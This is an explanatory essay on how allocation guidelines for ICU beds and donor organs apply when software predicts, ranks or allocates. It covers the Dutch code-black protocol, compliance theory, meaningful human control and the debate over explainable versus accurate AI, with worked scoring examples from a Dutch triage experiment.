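# Ethical guidelines and compliance when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources

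## What is scarce in medicine, and how do guidelines and AI systems decide who gets it?

A scarce medical resource is a treatment or piece of equipment that cannot go to everyone who needs it. Donor organs are always scarce. Intensive care beds, ventilators and dialysis machines become scarce when an epidemic or a disaster sends hospitals more patients than their staff can treat. Governments and medical associations write allocation guidelines that set out which considerations may decide who gets these resources. Software increasingly helps by estimating how long patients will live and sorting waiting lists, and in some experiments it makes the whole allocation. A human operator, such as a triage physician or the coordinator who places donor organs, is still responsible for the result. The subject here is whether operators follow the guidelines when software makes part of the decision, and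 how anyone else could tell.

Doctors had to make these decisions before software was involved. One night in 2021, a single intensive care bed was coming free at Providence Alaska Medical Center in Anchorage, the largest hospital in the state. Several patients already in the hospital, most of them with COVID-19, were waiting for it. So was someone in a remote rural community who needed a flight to Anchorage and emergency surgery. Steven Floerchinger, a doctor of 30 years' practice, and his colleagues judged that they had a better chance of saving one of the patients in the emergency room. The other patient had to wait, and died. Floerchinger's account appears in The Press Democrat's *In Alaska’s COVID crisis, doctors must decide who lives and who dies*. That September the hospital adopted a "crisis standard of care" (Michigan Public, 2021), and by early October its chief medical officer had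 counted at least eight rationing decisions (Advisory Board, 2021). In one of them, two critically ill COVID-19 patients needed the same specialised dialysis machine, and the one who had to wait later died.

Floerchinger's group based allocation on patients' chance of survival. They could instead have given priority to those who had waited longest or were youngest, or drawn lots, and each of these methods has serious defenders.

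Triage means sorting patients by priority when staff cannot treat all of them at once or in full. Emergency departments do a mild form of this daily, where even a patient with a sprained ankle eventually sees a doctor. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025) defines the harsher form relevant here as giving medical resources to one patient at the expense of another.

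Ordinary medicine has little room for such a trade, because a doctor is supposed to act for the patient in front of them. *Israeli Position Paper* (Steinberg, Levy-Lahad and colleagues, 2020), which sets out Israel's national guidelines, puts protecting the population first once there are more patients than staff and equipment can treat, and openly accepts that some individual patients may be worse off as a result. Until the Ministry of Health declares that resources no longer suffice, doctors must treat everyone without restrictive criteria. Turning away a patient who would benefit from a ventilator can therefore be a breach before the declaration and correct conduct after it.

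The organ shortage, by contrast, has no start date and nobody expects it to end, so the need to choose between patients is permanent. *Beyond generic principles* (Primc, 2026) notes that every organ that goes to one patient is an organ that another does not get. This is why countries generally govern organ allocation by nationwide rules instead of leaving it to each doctor. A permanent shortage also changes which rules make sense. Treating the sickest patient first is reasonable if the shortage will pass, because the less sick patient can have the next bed. But livers will still be scarce later, and today's less sick patient may be dying by then.

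### Four families of principles

That last argument comes from *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009), which sorts the candidate principles into four families. Writers still build on its list.

The first family of principles maximises benefit, measured either by the number of lives saved or by the number of life-years saved. These two measures can conflict. In their example, the choice is between saving one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would live another 10 years each. Counting lives favours the three older patients, while counting life-years favours the 20-year-old by 60 to 30. A doctor or programmer therefore cannot apply "maximise benefit" until somebody chooses which measure to use.

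The second is equal treatment. A bed or a kidney cannot be divided, so treating people equally means giving them equal chances, most simply through a lottery. Lotteries are quick, hard to corrupt and need almost no information about the patients, but they give someone who stands to gain four months the same odds as someone who stands to gain 40 years. Intensive care units commonly admit patients first come, first served, which seems like a natural lottery. Persad and his co-authors reject this method because it favours people who hear about the resource early, travel fast and have nobody at home to look after.

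The third family puts the worst off first, but people disagree about who is worst off. It may be the sickest patient, whom doctors partly prioritize when allocating hearts and livers, or the youngest, who has lived the fewest years.

The last family of principles gives priority to people who will be or have been useful to others. A health authority might prioritise workers who make influenza vaccine because they will save others, or a past organ donor who now needs an organ. The dangers are well known from Seattle in the 1960s, where committees allocated scarce dialysis partly by social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers. One critic objected that the policy disadvantaged nonconformists like Henry David Thoreau.

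Persad and colleagues distinguish insufficient principles from flawed ones. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters but can still be part of a larger system, while a flawed one counts something that should not matter and spoils any system that contains it. They class the lottery, youngest-first and both maximising principles as insufficient, and first come, first served and sickest-first as flawed. Their own proposal, the complete lives system, gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a full life, and also uses prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and, in some emergencies, usefulness. They also warn that clinical facts alone cannot settle an allocation. A survival estimate is more or less a fact, but giving the bed to the patient with the higher estimate is a value judgement, even when software makes the estimate.

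The public seems to lean toward the first family. Keßler and Krumpal showed 1,998 people in Europe and North America pairs of invented patients and asked which patient in each pair should get the only ventilator. Raising a patient's chance of survival from 20 to 80 percent made them about 30 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Being 75 instead of 25 made them about 28 points less likely. Whether a patient was already on a ventilator made no detectable difference, although many doctors and several legal systems consider taking a patient off a ventilator far graver than never starting. The Israeli commission split roughly evenly on that question and postponed it.

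Keßler and Krumpal classify youngest-first as a way to maximise life-years, while Persad's group classifies it as a way to help the worst off. These readings give different answers for a 25-year-old with a year to live, who has priority under the second because they have had little life, but not under the first because they have few years to gain. A guideline that gives the rule without the reason doesn't settle whether that patient should get priority.

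### What actual guidelines contain

In *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, Aquino, Rogers and colleagues (2021) collected 21 early COVID-19 guidelines for intensive care from 13 countries. They left out the United States because other reviewers had covered it. Thirteen of the guidelines explicitly commit to the greatest benefit for the greatest number. Eighteen rank patients by short-term prognosis and 15 by long-term prognosis. Thirteen rule out favoring COVID-19 patients over others with equal need.

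The guidelines agree less on other criteria. Twelve use age in some way and three reject it. Nine consider disability, often through a frailty score, and only the Spanish health ministry's guideline excludes it. Three accept first come, first served, usually as a last resort, and five reject it. The review's text and table differ on social worth. According to the text, all but one of the guidelines prohibit the criterion, but the table lists six with an explicit ban and one, from the Spanish intensive care society, that tells doctors to take a patient's social value into account.

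These differences would affect which patients get treated. The Spanish society lists cognitive impairment as a ground for exclusion, while the German Medical Association says dementia must not lead to blanket exclusion. A patient with dementia could therefore be excluded in Madrid but eligible in Berlin, with both doctors following their guidelines. Aquino and colleagues also found little or no guidance on what to do when two criteria in the same document conflict.

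Ethicists disagree about which rules these guidelines contain. Joebges and Biller-Andorno (2020), in *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage*, compared six European guidelines and found that none favoured a lottery or first come, first served. The larger review, however, counts Belgium's guideline as favouring both between patients of comparable urgency, and quotes the relevant sentence. Such disagreements mean that scoring people on whether they followed the guidelines will not be simple.

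The Dutch protocol is the most useful of these for that purpose because it sets out a sequence of steps. *Draaiboek Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname* (2020), by the Federatie Medisch Specialisten (the national federation of medical specialists) and the Royal Dutch Medical Association, covers "code black". In a written answer to the lower house of parliament, the government described code black as the point where doctors must choose between patients on non-medical grounds. The whole country enters the crisis phase together, once more than 80 percent of intensive care places are full after every possible expansion and the use of German beds. No hospital can declare the crisis phase alone or adapt the rules.

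Medical criteria come first: exclusions for patients very unlikely to survive, then stricter ones, then a comparison of survival chances. Patients who arrive one after another still get beds in order of arrival. Comparison starts when a second patient turns up before the triage team has decided and the bed is filled. If the medical comparison leaves a tie, the team works down this list:

1. The patient who will probably need intensive care for a shorter time goes first, because the bed can then save more people.
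2. A care worker who has COVID-19 goes first, but only after frequent risky contact with patients in a sector with a recognised shortage of protective equipment.
3. The patient from the younger generation goes first. The generations are 0 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 80, and 80 and over.
4. The team draws lots.

All four families appear here, and the reasons given for each rule show which family it belongs to. Care workers get priority because society owes them something for a risk it failed to protect them from, which is the backward-looking kind of usefulness. The drafters also considered the argument that hospitals need these workers back, but dropped it because recovery after intensive care takes too long. The age rule rests on "fair innings", the idea that everyone should have a similar chance to pass through the stages of life, so it belongs to the family that favors the worst off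 and is not based on life-years gained.

The drafters admit that the age rule is awkward near the boundaries between age bands. If a 59-year-old and a 61-year-old arrive together with equal survival chances and equal expected stays, and neither is a care worker, the 59-year-old gets the bed. The rule could equally favor a 41-year-old over a 60-year-old, yet two patients 18 years apart in the same generation would go to the lottery. The drafters reply that any other set of age bands would have boundaries too.

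Teams may not consider social position, disability as such, ability to pay, personal connections, ethnicity, nationality, legal status or sex. They also may not consider patients' quality of life before the illness or whether patients brought the illness on themselves. They may not stop treating someone already in intensive care to make room for a patient who ranks higher. A team has at least three doctors, including an intensive care specialist. It does not hear appeals, but it must record its reasons so that others can trace and check each decision.

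In January 2021 the minister for medical care, Tamara van Ark, planned to ban the age rule, but a majority in parliament opposed the ban, according to NL Times' *MP's against plan to ban age selection in overcrowded ICUs* (2021). In *Motie van het lid Jetten c.s* (2021), Jetten asked the government to reconsider, arguing that doctors and ethicists had arrived at a careful standard with broad support. Intensive care doctors were less troubled by the issue because they already considered age in their everyday judgements about who would survive and recover, as one of them explained in *The development of Dutch COVID-19 ICU triage guidelines*.

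The Netherlands never reached code black, but former prime minister Mark Rutte told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that the country had only just prevented it, according to NL Times' *Former PM Rutte* (2026). *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which eight triage teams in four hospitals applied the protocol to 16 fictitious patient files. The teams mostly agreed, with some odd exceptions. One file described a 22-year-old woman admitted with an intoxication after her eighth suicide attempt. Two teams gave her the first bed, a third ranked her sixth, and the fourth did not admit her. Some teams added their own considerations, partly to avoid deciding by age group.

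In the United States, the American Medical Association (AMA) takes a different approach in its ethics opinion on limited resources, which applies one list of criteria to both standing and sudden shortages. Physicians may consider urgency of need, the likelihood and expected duration of benefit, and the change in quality of life. In limited circumstances, they may also consider the amount of resources a treatment takes. They may not consider social worth, perceived obstacles to treatment, the patient's contribution to the illness, past use of resources or "other non-medical characteristics". When patients do not differ substantially, physicians should use an objective, flexible and transparent mechanism, though the AMA does not name one. They should also explain the policy to patients who are denied the resource.

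The Dutch guideline's title calls its age rule non-medical. On a plain reading, a team that applied this rule to the pair aged 59 and 61 would comply in Utrecht but breach the AMA's list in Chicago. Compliance always means following a particular guideline, and a system built for one guideline keeps that guideline's choices when it is used elsewhere.

### What the software does, and which kinds are in use

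In 2020 Joebges and Biller-Andorno ended their comparison by asking whether artificial intelligence could assist in such decisions. It can have four roles, which the same two patients illustrate. A predictive system estimates each patient's chance of survival at, say, 70 percent. A ranking system applies the tie-breakers and places the 59-year-old above the 61-year-old. An advisory system recommends admitting the 59-year-old, perhaps with a reason, and leaves the decision to the physician. A system that executes the decision assigns the bed itself. A system that only predicts needs no allocation guideline, but the other three must contain one, even if nobody wrote it down.

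Systems also differ in how they produce their output. With a fixed scoring rule, people choose the criteria and weights, and anyone with the patient's data can recalculate the score. American organ allocation has long used points for waiting time, urgency and matching, and Persad and colleagues noted that almost any principle could be turned into points. A model trained on data gets its weights from the records of past patients. Simple models are statistical formulas that a doctor can read. Complex ones, especially deep neural networks, often predict better but are much harder to explain, so it may be impossible to tell a patient why someone else ranked higher. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text. A user gives the model a description of the patients and an instruction in ordinary words, and it answers in ordinary words. Even when its instructions include the guideline,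 tendencies learned in training may still influence its answers.

Real systems mix these. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has matched donor livers to adults through a national scheme with a Transplant Benefit Score, described in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains the choice behind it. A scheme could pick the patient in greatest need, or the one who would live longest after the operation (utility), or the one who would gain the most extra life from it (benefit). With invented numbers:

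| Patient | Expected survival without transplant | Expected survival with transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 years | 14 years | 8 years |
| B | 1 year | 11 years | 10 years |
| C | 3 months | 4 years | 3 years 9 months |

C ranks first by need, A by utility and B by benefit. The British scheme ranks patients by benefit. It estimates benefit from patient data, as a trained model would, but people decide which factors the calculation includes. A monitoring report by NHS Blood and Transplant records that staff updated the estimates in October 2022, and that in May 2023, after committee discussions, they set one factor to zero in the models for patients without cancer, so it no longer counted. The factor, whether the patient was in hospital at the time, was a statistically significant predictor of survival. A review of the scheme has since finished, and its results are moving into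 implementation, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*.

In 2026, Britain and the United States use formulas to rank patients every day. In the United States, a computer produces the match run, the ranked list of candidates for each donor organ. Doctors also use predictions from classical statistics, and Primc gives the example of iChoose Kidney, which estimates a patient's risk of death on dialysis and after a transplant so that doctor and patient can compare the two together. Machine learning in the stricter sense is still mostly at the research, development or pilot stage in transplantation, according to Primc's account from September 2026, although such models predict more accurately than the older scores who will die waiting or lose a graft.

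The examples for intensive care are further from clinical use. *How Will AI Shape the Future of Pandemic Response?* describes models that Yu and colleagues built to predict which COVID-19 patients will need a ventilator. *Combined Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation for Healthcare Process Optimization* reports that Kim and colleagues (2021) combined a prognosis model with a simulation of patient arrivals to find the admission thresholds that would keep deaths lowest. The evidence on the executing role comes from simulated triage, chiefly the Dutch experiments published in 2021 and 2025, so it cannot show how many hospitals, if any, let software make the allocation outright.

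Language models are still at the testing stage. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compare their answers to allocation dilemmas with those of people, who often hesitate or contradict themselves on such questions. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that when the standard principles of medical ethics conflicted, all 11 models chose justice most often. Their answers mostly treated justice as equal shares, and much less often as priority by need. Those dilemmas were about rare diseases, and the models might respond differently to triage prompts. If the preference carries over, it would be hard to reconcile with the 13 guidelines under which doctors should maximise benefit.

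## What does it mean for an operator to comply with an allocation guideline?

An operator complies with an allocation guideline by doing what it requires, even if the AI system's output or their own conscience favours something else. All three usually agree, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Suppose patients aged 59 and 61 are tied for one free bed. The Dutch crisis protocol gives priority to the younger, but the software recommends the 61-year-old because somebody entered the age bands wrongly. The doctor on duty thinks age should never decide and would rather draw lots. She complies with the protocol only if she gives the bed to the 59-year-old.

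| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline allows the advice | Compliant | Compliant only if the guideline also allows what the operator does instead |
| Guideline forbids the advice | Breach | Compliant only if the guideline allows what the operator does instead |

The lower left cell is troubling because an operator can follow the software's recommendations for a whole shift and breach the guideline every time. Overriding the software doesn't ensure compliance either, since an operator who rejects a forbidden recommendation may replace it with another forbidden choice. The rate at which operators accept recommendations therefore measures only their agreement with the software. To learn anything about compliance, a hospital would also have to know which recommendations the guideline allowed.

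Whether a doctor who follows conscience is complying depends on whether the guideline gives an answer. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), who ran the later of the two Dutch triage experiments, give the example of a guideline that favours younger patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones. It does not tell a doctor how to choose between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one. The experimenters told participants to decide as they thought best in such cases, so those who followed their conscience were still following the instructions. The real Dutch protocol leaves less room for conscience because its last step is a lottery. When teams tested it on paper, some added their own considerations, which was a breach because it replaced the guideline with conscience, though it may have been admirable.

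### Acting in line with a rule, and acting because of it

If a doctor accepts the software's correct advice without thinking, the right patient gets the bed. Whether she has complied with the allocation guideline depends on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between conforming to a reason and complying with it. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) explains that a person conforms to a reason by acting in accordance with it, and complies by acting for that reason. *The Methods of Normativity* (Hass, 2017) gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light because a passenger asked. The driver has complied with the passenger's wish but merely conformed to the traffic law. An operator who accepts every recommendation is in much the same position, because she complies with the software and merely conforms to the guideline whenever the software is right.

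Triage researchers use "compliance" more loosely, to mean what Raz would call conformity. A compliance rate is the share of decisions that match the guideline, regardless of what led to them.

For many purposes, conforming to the guideline is enough, and a patient has little reason to care what the doctor was thinking. Heuer holds that there is normally nothing wrong with someone who isn't guided by a reason, provided they conform to it. Being guided by the reason is useful mainly because it can make conforming more likely.

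Some obligations, though, also concern the grounds on which people act. They include what Raz called an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other considerations. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should not cancel because a neighbour is serving a delicious brunch. The brunch is still as good a reason to go next door as it was before, but the promise rules out acting on it. Allocation guidelines contain many such exclusions. A Dutch triage team, for example, may not base its decisions on ability to pay or personal connections, however strongly a team member may be inclined to do so.

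An excluded consideration can favor the same patient as the rule. For example, the doctor might give the bed to the 59-year-old because he is her cousin, when the protocol would have given it to him anyway. Heuer argues that it does not matter why someone keeps a lunch promise, because the exclusion applies only to reasons for breaking it. On that model, giving the cousin the bed is unobjectionable. But Heuer also describes a parent who promises to choose a school based only on the child's interests, which is a promise about the reasons for the choice. A ban on considering personal connections looks much more like the school promise than the lunch promise. If so, the doctor has broken the guideline even though she gave the bed to the right patient, and counting correctly filled beds would not reveal the violation.

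Scholars disagree about how much Raz demanded. He wrote that reasons for action are ordinarily only reasons to conform. Hass argues that binding rules must be an exception in Raz's system, since a rule that required only conformity would add nothing to the reasons people already had. Hass then objects that to comply in this strict sense, a person would have to isolate one set of reasons from all the others and act on it alone. He draws on the philosophy of art and on neuroscience to argue that human minds do not work that way.

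If Hass is right, perhaps no doctor has ever assigned a bed purely because a protocol required it, and auditing motives is hopeless. A more modest test, which avoids this problem, is whether the doctor would have decided differently if the guideline had been different or the software's advice had been wrong. A doctor with mixed motives can pass this test, but one who accepts the advice by reflex fails it even when the advice is correct.

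Conscientious operators can also face a conflict between a rule and the reason for it. Normally, if saving lives justifies a rule, and the rule justifies giving a patient the bed, then saving lives justifies giving that patient the bed. On Hass's reading, Raz rejects this inference, and the doctor must act on the rule itself. In the Dutch simulation, the guideline sent severely ill but fairly fit patients to intensive care. A participant who expected such a patient to survive on an ordinary ward could put them there and keep the bed for somebody worse. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants did look ahead in this way, although their design could not confirm it. Anyone who did broke the rule to serve its purpose. The instructions supported both courses, since they told participants to follow the guidelines as closely as possible and also to do good for as many patients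 as possible.

### Three kinds of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues look beyond single decisions and ask whether the person leading a human-AI team controls what the team does. They divide that control into three components.

Subjective control is the operator's experience of being in charge, which means having time to monitor the software, understanding what it is doing, and being content with the decisions afterwards. Normative control is the ability to make the team meet the requirements of an external authority, such as the body that issued a triage guideline. Moral control is the ability to make the team act in line with the operator's personal values. The experimenters measured all three in 21 volunteers without medical training who played doctors during a simulated code black.

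The components of control can conflict, and compliance with a guideline depends on normative control. Suppose an operator believes that women should get beds before men and configures the software accordingly. She has moral control and very likely feels in charge, but her configuration violates the Dutch protocol, which bars teams from considering sex. Another operator might comply by applying the age rule faithfully, despite disliking it and feeling miserable afterwards.

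Compliance is also difficult to observe. The experimenters had an expert check whether the team's decisions matched the guideline, but they call adherence only a "weak measure" of normative control, because a team can meet the norms by coincidence, without deliberate control by the human. For example, software that sorted patients by surname would sometimes pick the right one.

They give more weight to sustained adherence, arguing that systematic alignment with the norms over time generally does demonstrate normative control, especially when other evidence supports it, such as the participant's own explanations. This is only partly convincing. A long run of correct decisions makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show who was responsible for them. If a careful programmer has built the guideline into the software, the operator could pay no attention while the team, controlled by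 someone else, makes a thousand correct decisions in a row.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) addressed this problem in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical account from the debate on autonomous weapons. They examined when people remain responsible for what a largely independent machine does. They argued that having a human present is not enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little, and proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

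Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer. The mercury moves when the temperature changes and stays put when only the humidity does, so it tracks temperature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the underlying idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which turns on what would happen if things were otherwise. Applied to the Dutch priority for certain care workers, it gives two conditions:

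- If a patient did not meet the criteria for the priority, the software would not apply it.
- If a patient did meet them, the software would apply it.

Both have to hold across a wide range of situations, including ones that have not come up yet. The standard warning is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies unfailingly but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A triage system could go wrong in the same way. Suppose all the eligible care workers in its test cases had come through the hospital's staff clinic, and the software had learned to give priority to anyone from that clinic. It would make no mistakes until an infected nurse arrived by ambulance and was not given priority.

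A good record can therefore be weak evidence that the guideline controls the team's decisions. Control depends on how the team would behave if the facts or the guideline changed, and past decisions show this only if they happened to include the awkward cases.

Under the definition of meaningful human control, the reasons a system tracks must be human, but they need not be the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow a system to follow the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead. A triage system that followed the national protocol against the wishes of the doctor on duty could therefore be under meaningful human control. They also accept that a system under such control may pursue bad goals. Software that faithfully carried out a hospital director's order to favour wealthy donors would be under human control but would breach nearly any guideline. A system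 therefore has to meet two separate requirements, meaningful human control and compliance with the guideline.

*Reasons for meaningful human control* raises a deeper difficulty with tracking. If the tracking condition is to help decide who is responsible, reasons have to be agent-relative, belonging to particular people in particular positions. On many versions of consequentialism, however, a reason to bring about a good result is a reason for everybody. This objection has some force here because many allocation guidelines aim at the greatest total benefit. Still, medical practice does seem to treat reasons as relative to roles, since the doctor treating a patient is supposed to want the bed for that patient, while the triage team is not supposed to favor that patient.

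Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who helps design or use it and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. That person need not be in control at the moment of the outcome. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to pilots, who should check before a flight whether the cockpit systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check and then cannot avoid a collision is responsible for having skipped it. If a proper check would have revealed nothing, the designers or the maintenance staff are responsible instead.

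A triage doctor has a similar duty before her shift starts. She should find out whether the software contains the current version of the guideline, which cases it handles badly and whether she can overrule it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. A doctor who has a few seconds per patient and no permission to override the ranking has very little of either, which limits what anyone can ask of her.

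### Can instructions given beforehand count?

Under supervised autonomy, the operator instructs the AI in advance and the AI then decides for every patient. By the logic of tracing, this can count as compliance. Van den Bosch and colleagues also accept that people can exercise control before a morally sensitive situation arises, by defining when and how the machine may act. A doctor who has read the protocol, checked that the software applies it and tested it on difficult cases has arguably done more to comply than a colleague who clicks "accept" on 40 recommendations a night.

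When the instructions do not clearly cover a case, such as the choice between the fit older patient and the unfit younger one, the software produces a result that nobody who understands the guideline has considered. So giving instructions beforehand seems to count as compliance only if the operator understands them, they reflect the guideline, and the software can return unsettled cases to the operator.

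Van den Bosch and colleagues are more pessimistic after running their experiment. They conclude that prior control contributes little to meaningful human control, partly because their pre-instructed teams followed the guidelines less well than the teams in which the human stayed involved. They also cite an earlier study in which medical experts tended to dissociate themselves from an agent's decisions.

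This was a weak test of the idea, though. Instead of writing out instructions, participants answered at most eight short questions about age, gender, marital status and profession, and the experimenters' software turned the answers into an algorithm that ran alongside the guideline rules. The experimenters later judged this method unsuitable for finding out people's values. The result is evidence against using brief instructions from people who never saw how the software would use them, but it doesn't show how a trained physician would do with a protocol she had checked and rehearsed.

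### Duties about how the decision is made

Some guideline requirements concern documentation and communication rather than which patient gets the bed. The Dutch protocol requires teams to record their reasons, and the AMA calls for explaining the policy to patients. A team breaks the Dutch protocol if it picks the wrong patient, even with good documentation, or if it picks the right one without recording why.

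The best-known account of such duties is "accountability for reasonableness", which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for setting priorities in health care when resources are limited. People who will never agree on who deserves a hospital bed may still accept a decision if the process was fair. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the account as requiring a transparent process, a public rationale, and an open mechanism for revising decisions.

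The Dutch protocol does well on the first two counts, since its drafters published the rules along with the reasons for each. It does less well on revision. Parliament debated the age rule in public, but a patient whom the team turns away cannot appeal. The lack of an appeal is easy to defend in intensive care, because a patient who needs a ventilator tonight cannot wait days for a hearing. It is much harder to defend for organ transplants, where people may wait for months and a mistake in someone's score can still be corrected in time.

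Consistency is the procedural duty software should be best at. The Dutch teams that disagreed widely about one young woman's file would have found it hard to justify their disagreement to her or to the other patients. A fixed scoring program gives the same file the same rank every time. But it also applies its errors consistently, so a mistyped age band will affect every patient near the boundary until someone finds it.

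AI causes the most difficulty with giving reasons, because a doctor may be unable to explain a neural network's ranking.

### Does fair procedure require explainable AI?

Rueda and colleagues argue that explainability, meaning that people can understand how and why a system arrived at a particular output, is indispensable to a fair procedure. Without it, they argue, nobody can check a ranking for bias or trace who was responsible for the ranking. They accept that accuracy also matters a great deal for outcomes, because better predictions lead to fewer wasted organs.

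In liver allocation, the score that most countries have used to rank patients, MELD, predicts short-term mortality from three blood tests. The British Transplant Benefit Score uses 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, but a specialist can still work out how much each contributes. Neural networks are better at predicting which donor-recipient pairings will succeed, but they do not show the weight of each variable. Even if developers leave out a patient's address, occupation, gender and ethnicity, the network may infer some of this information from combinations of clinical data. A patient might then die on the waiting list partly because of where they lived, without anyone being able to tell.

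The philosopher Alex John London makes the opposing case. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still cannot fully explain lithium, but evidence that these treatments helped justified their use. London thinks medical AI should meet the same standard. He would test whether a system is accurate at a specific task, use it only for that task, and not give up accuracy for the sake of an explanation. Because less accurate predictions can also kill people, some writers have even called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to that charge.

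The comparison with lithium is weaker for allocation than for treatment. A patient who takes a poorly understood drug stands to benefit from it and can refuse it, but a patient who loses a liver to someone with a higher score gets nothing from the score's accuracy and had no say in its use. The patient who loses the liver therefore has a claim to be given a reason, and the lithium patient does not. London can reply that if the hospital switches to a simpler and less accurate score, someone who would have lived will die, and that person has a complaint too. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge this complaint but do not change their position.

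Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, which had saved them. A hospital that used these ratings to allocate intensive care beds would have withheld them from patients whom intensive care was keeping alive. For London, the mistake would be to use the model for a decision on which nobody had validated it. That seems right, and avoiding the mistake doesn't strictly require an explanation of the model's predictions. But somebody has to notice that predicting who will die and deciding who needs intensive care are different tasks, and this is much easier when a doctor can see that the model treats asthma as lowering a patient's risk.

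Rueda and colleagues similarly distinguish a prediction from a distributive decision. An operator who doesn't know how the software estimated each patient's chance can still explain and defend the rule that the patient with the better chance gets the bed. They add that an institution can explain why it adopted an opaque system, what precautions the developer took against bias and which ethical criteria govern the final choice. So although they describe explainability as indispensable, they allow opaque algorithms in some circumstances. They worry more about opacity when some patients will go without the resource than when everyone will eventually get it and only the order is at stake.

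Rueda and colleagues also report evidence that fits poorly with their thesis. In surveys by Nussberger and colleagues, people valued both accuracy and explainability but tended to choose accuracy when they had to trade one for the other in allocating scarce treatments. Most members of two citizens' juries also chose accuracy for kidney transplants, though they preferred explainability in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues fairly answer that a vote cannot settle an ethical question. They also point out that the trade-off may not last, since some medical systems already achieve satisfactory levels of both.

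Which side is right about compliance depends on what the guideline contains. If it only tells doctors to rank patients by survival, London's standard is enough, because a well-tested prediction lets the operator follow the rule and its inner workings hardly matter. But most guidelines also prohibit some considerations, and for these Rueda and colleagues have the better argument, because accuracy cannot show that a system excludes them. A model might be accurate because it has inferred a patient's ethnicity or income, both of which can be associated with survival. An operator who relies on such a model cannot honestly say that these factors played no part.

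Some explanations are poor evidence of compliance. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a distinction by Boris Babic and colleagues between interpretable systems, which make decisions with a formula that people can read, and explainable ones, in which a black box makes the decision and a second, simpler formula approximates what it did. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that such approximations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. That may well be true when a doctor has weighed the case herself. But an approximation is much less useful as evidence that the software obeyed a ban, because it can give an acceptable reason for a ranking that the black box produced on other grounds. The file would then look like the one for the doctor's cousin, in which the right patient got the bed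 and the form gave a permitted reason.

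## How does an AI system apply an allocation guideline, and where does it depart from it?

Van den Bosch and colleagues published an appendix with the full method behind the software in the 2025 Dutch experiment, so anyone who has a patient's details can redo the calculation by hand. The method shows how a program can incorporate a guideline, and how easily an operator can add their own preferences alongside it.

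Participants sent each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. The software, which the experimenters call an agent, starts from the severity of the patient's symptoms: 1 point for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. It then scores five traits between −1 and +1, adds them up and divides by five:

triage score = severity + (fitness + age + profession + gender + marital status) ÷ 5

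Patients who score 3 or more go to intensive care, those who score at least 2 but less than 3 go to the ward, and those who score below 2 go home. If no bed of the right kind is available, the agent moves the patient one level down.

The guideline sets the values for age and profession. Patients up to 20 get +1 for age, and each older generation gets half a point less, down to −1 for those over 80. A care worker who caught the virus on duty gets +1 for profession, and everybody else gets 0. Fitness ranges from −1 for very low to +1 for very high. Gender and marital status have no guideline value, so they have no effect unless the operator wants them to count.

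Under dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy, the agent also incorporated the operator's answers to a few questions about who deserves priority. The operator's views on gender and marital status filled the two blanks in the formula, while their views on age and profession replaced the guideline's values for those factors.

The appendix describes an operator who favours older patients, women, married people and care workers. One patient is a single male librarian aged 28, and the other is a married nurse aged 62. Both have moderate symptoms and low fitness. The columns headed "guideline" show the same formula's results when the operator has no preferences, assuming the nurse did not catch the virus at work.

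| | Librarian, guideline | Librarian, operator | Nurse, guideline | Nurse, operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Age | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Profession | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gender | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Marital status | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Traits ÷ 5 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Triage score | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Destination | Ward | Home | Home | Ward |

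The operator's preferences swap the two patients' places. The row for profession is unusual because she agrees with the guideline that care workers should come first, yet stating that preference departs further from the guideline than giving no opinion would have. Her stated preference drops the condition that the workers caught the virus on duty and takes a full point from everyone else.

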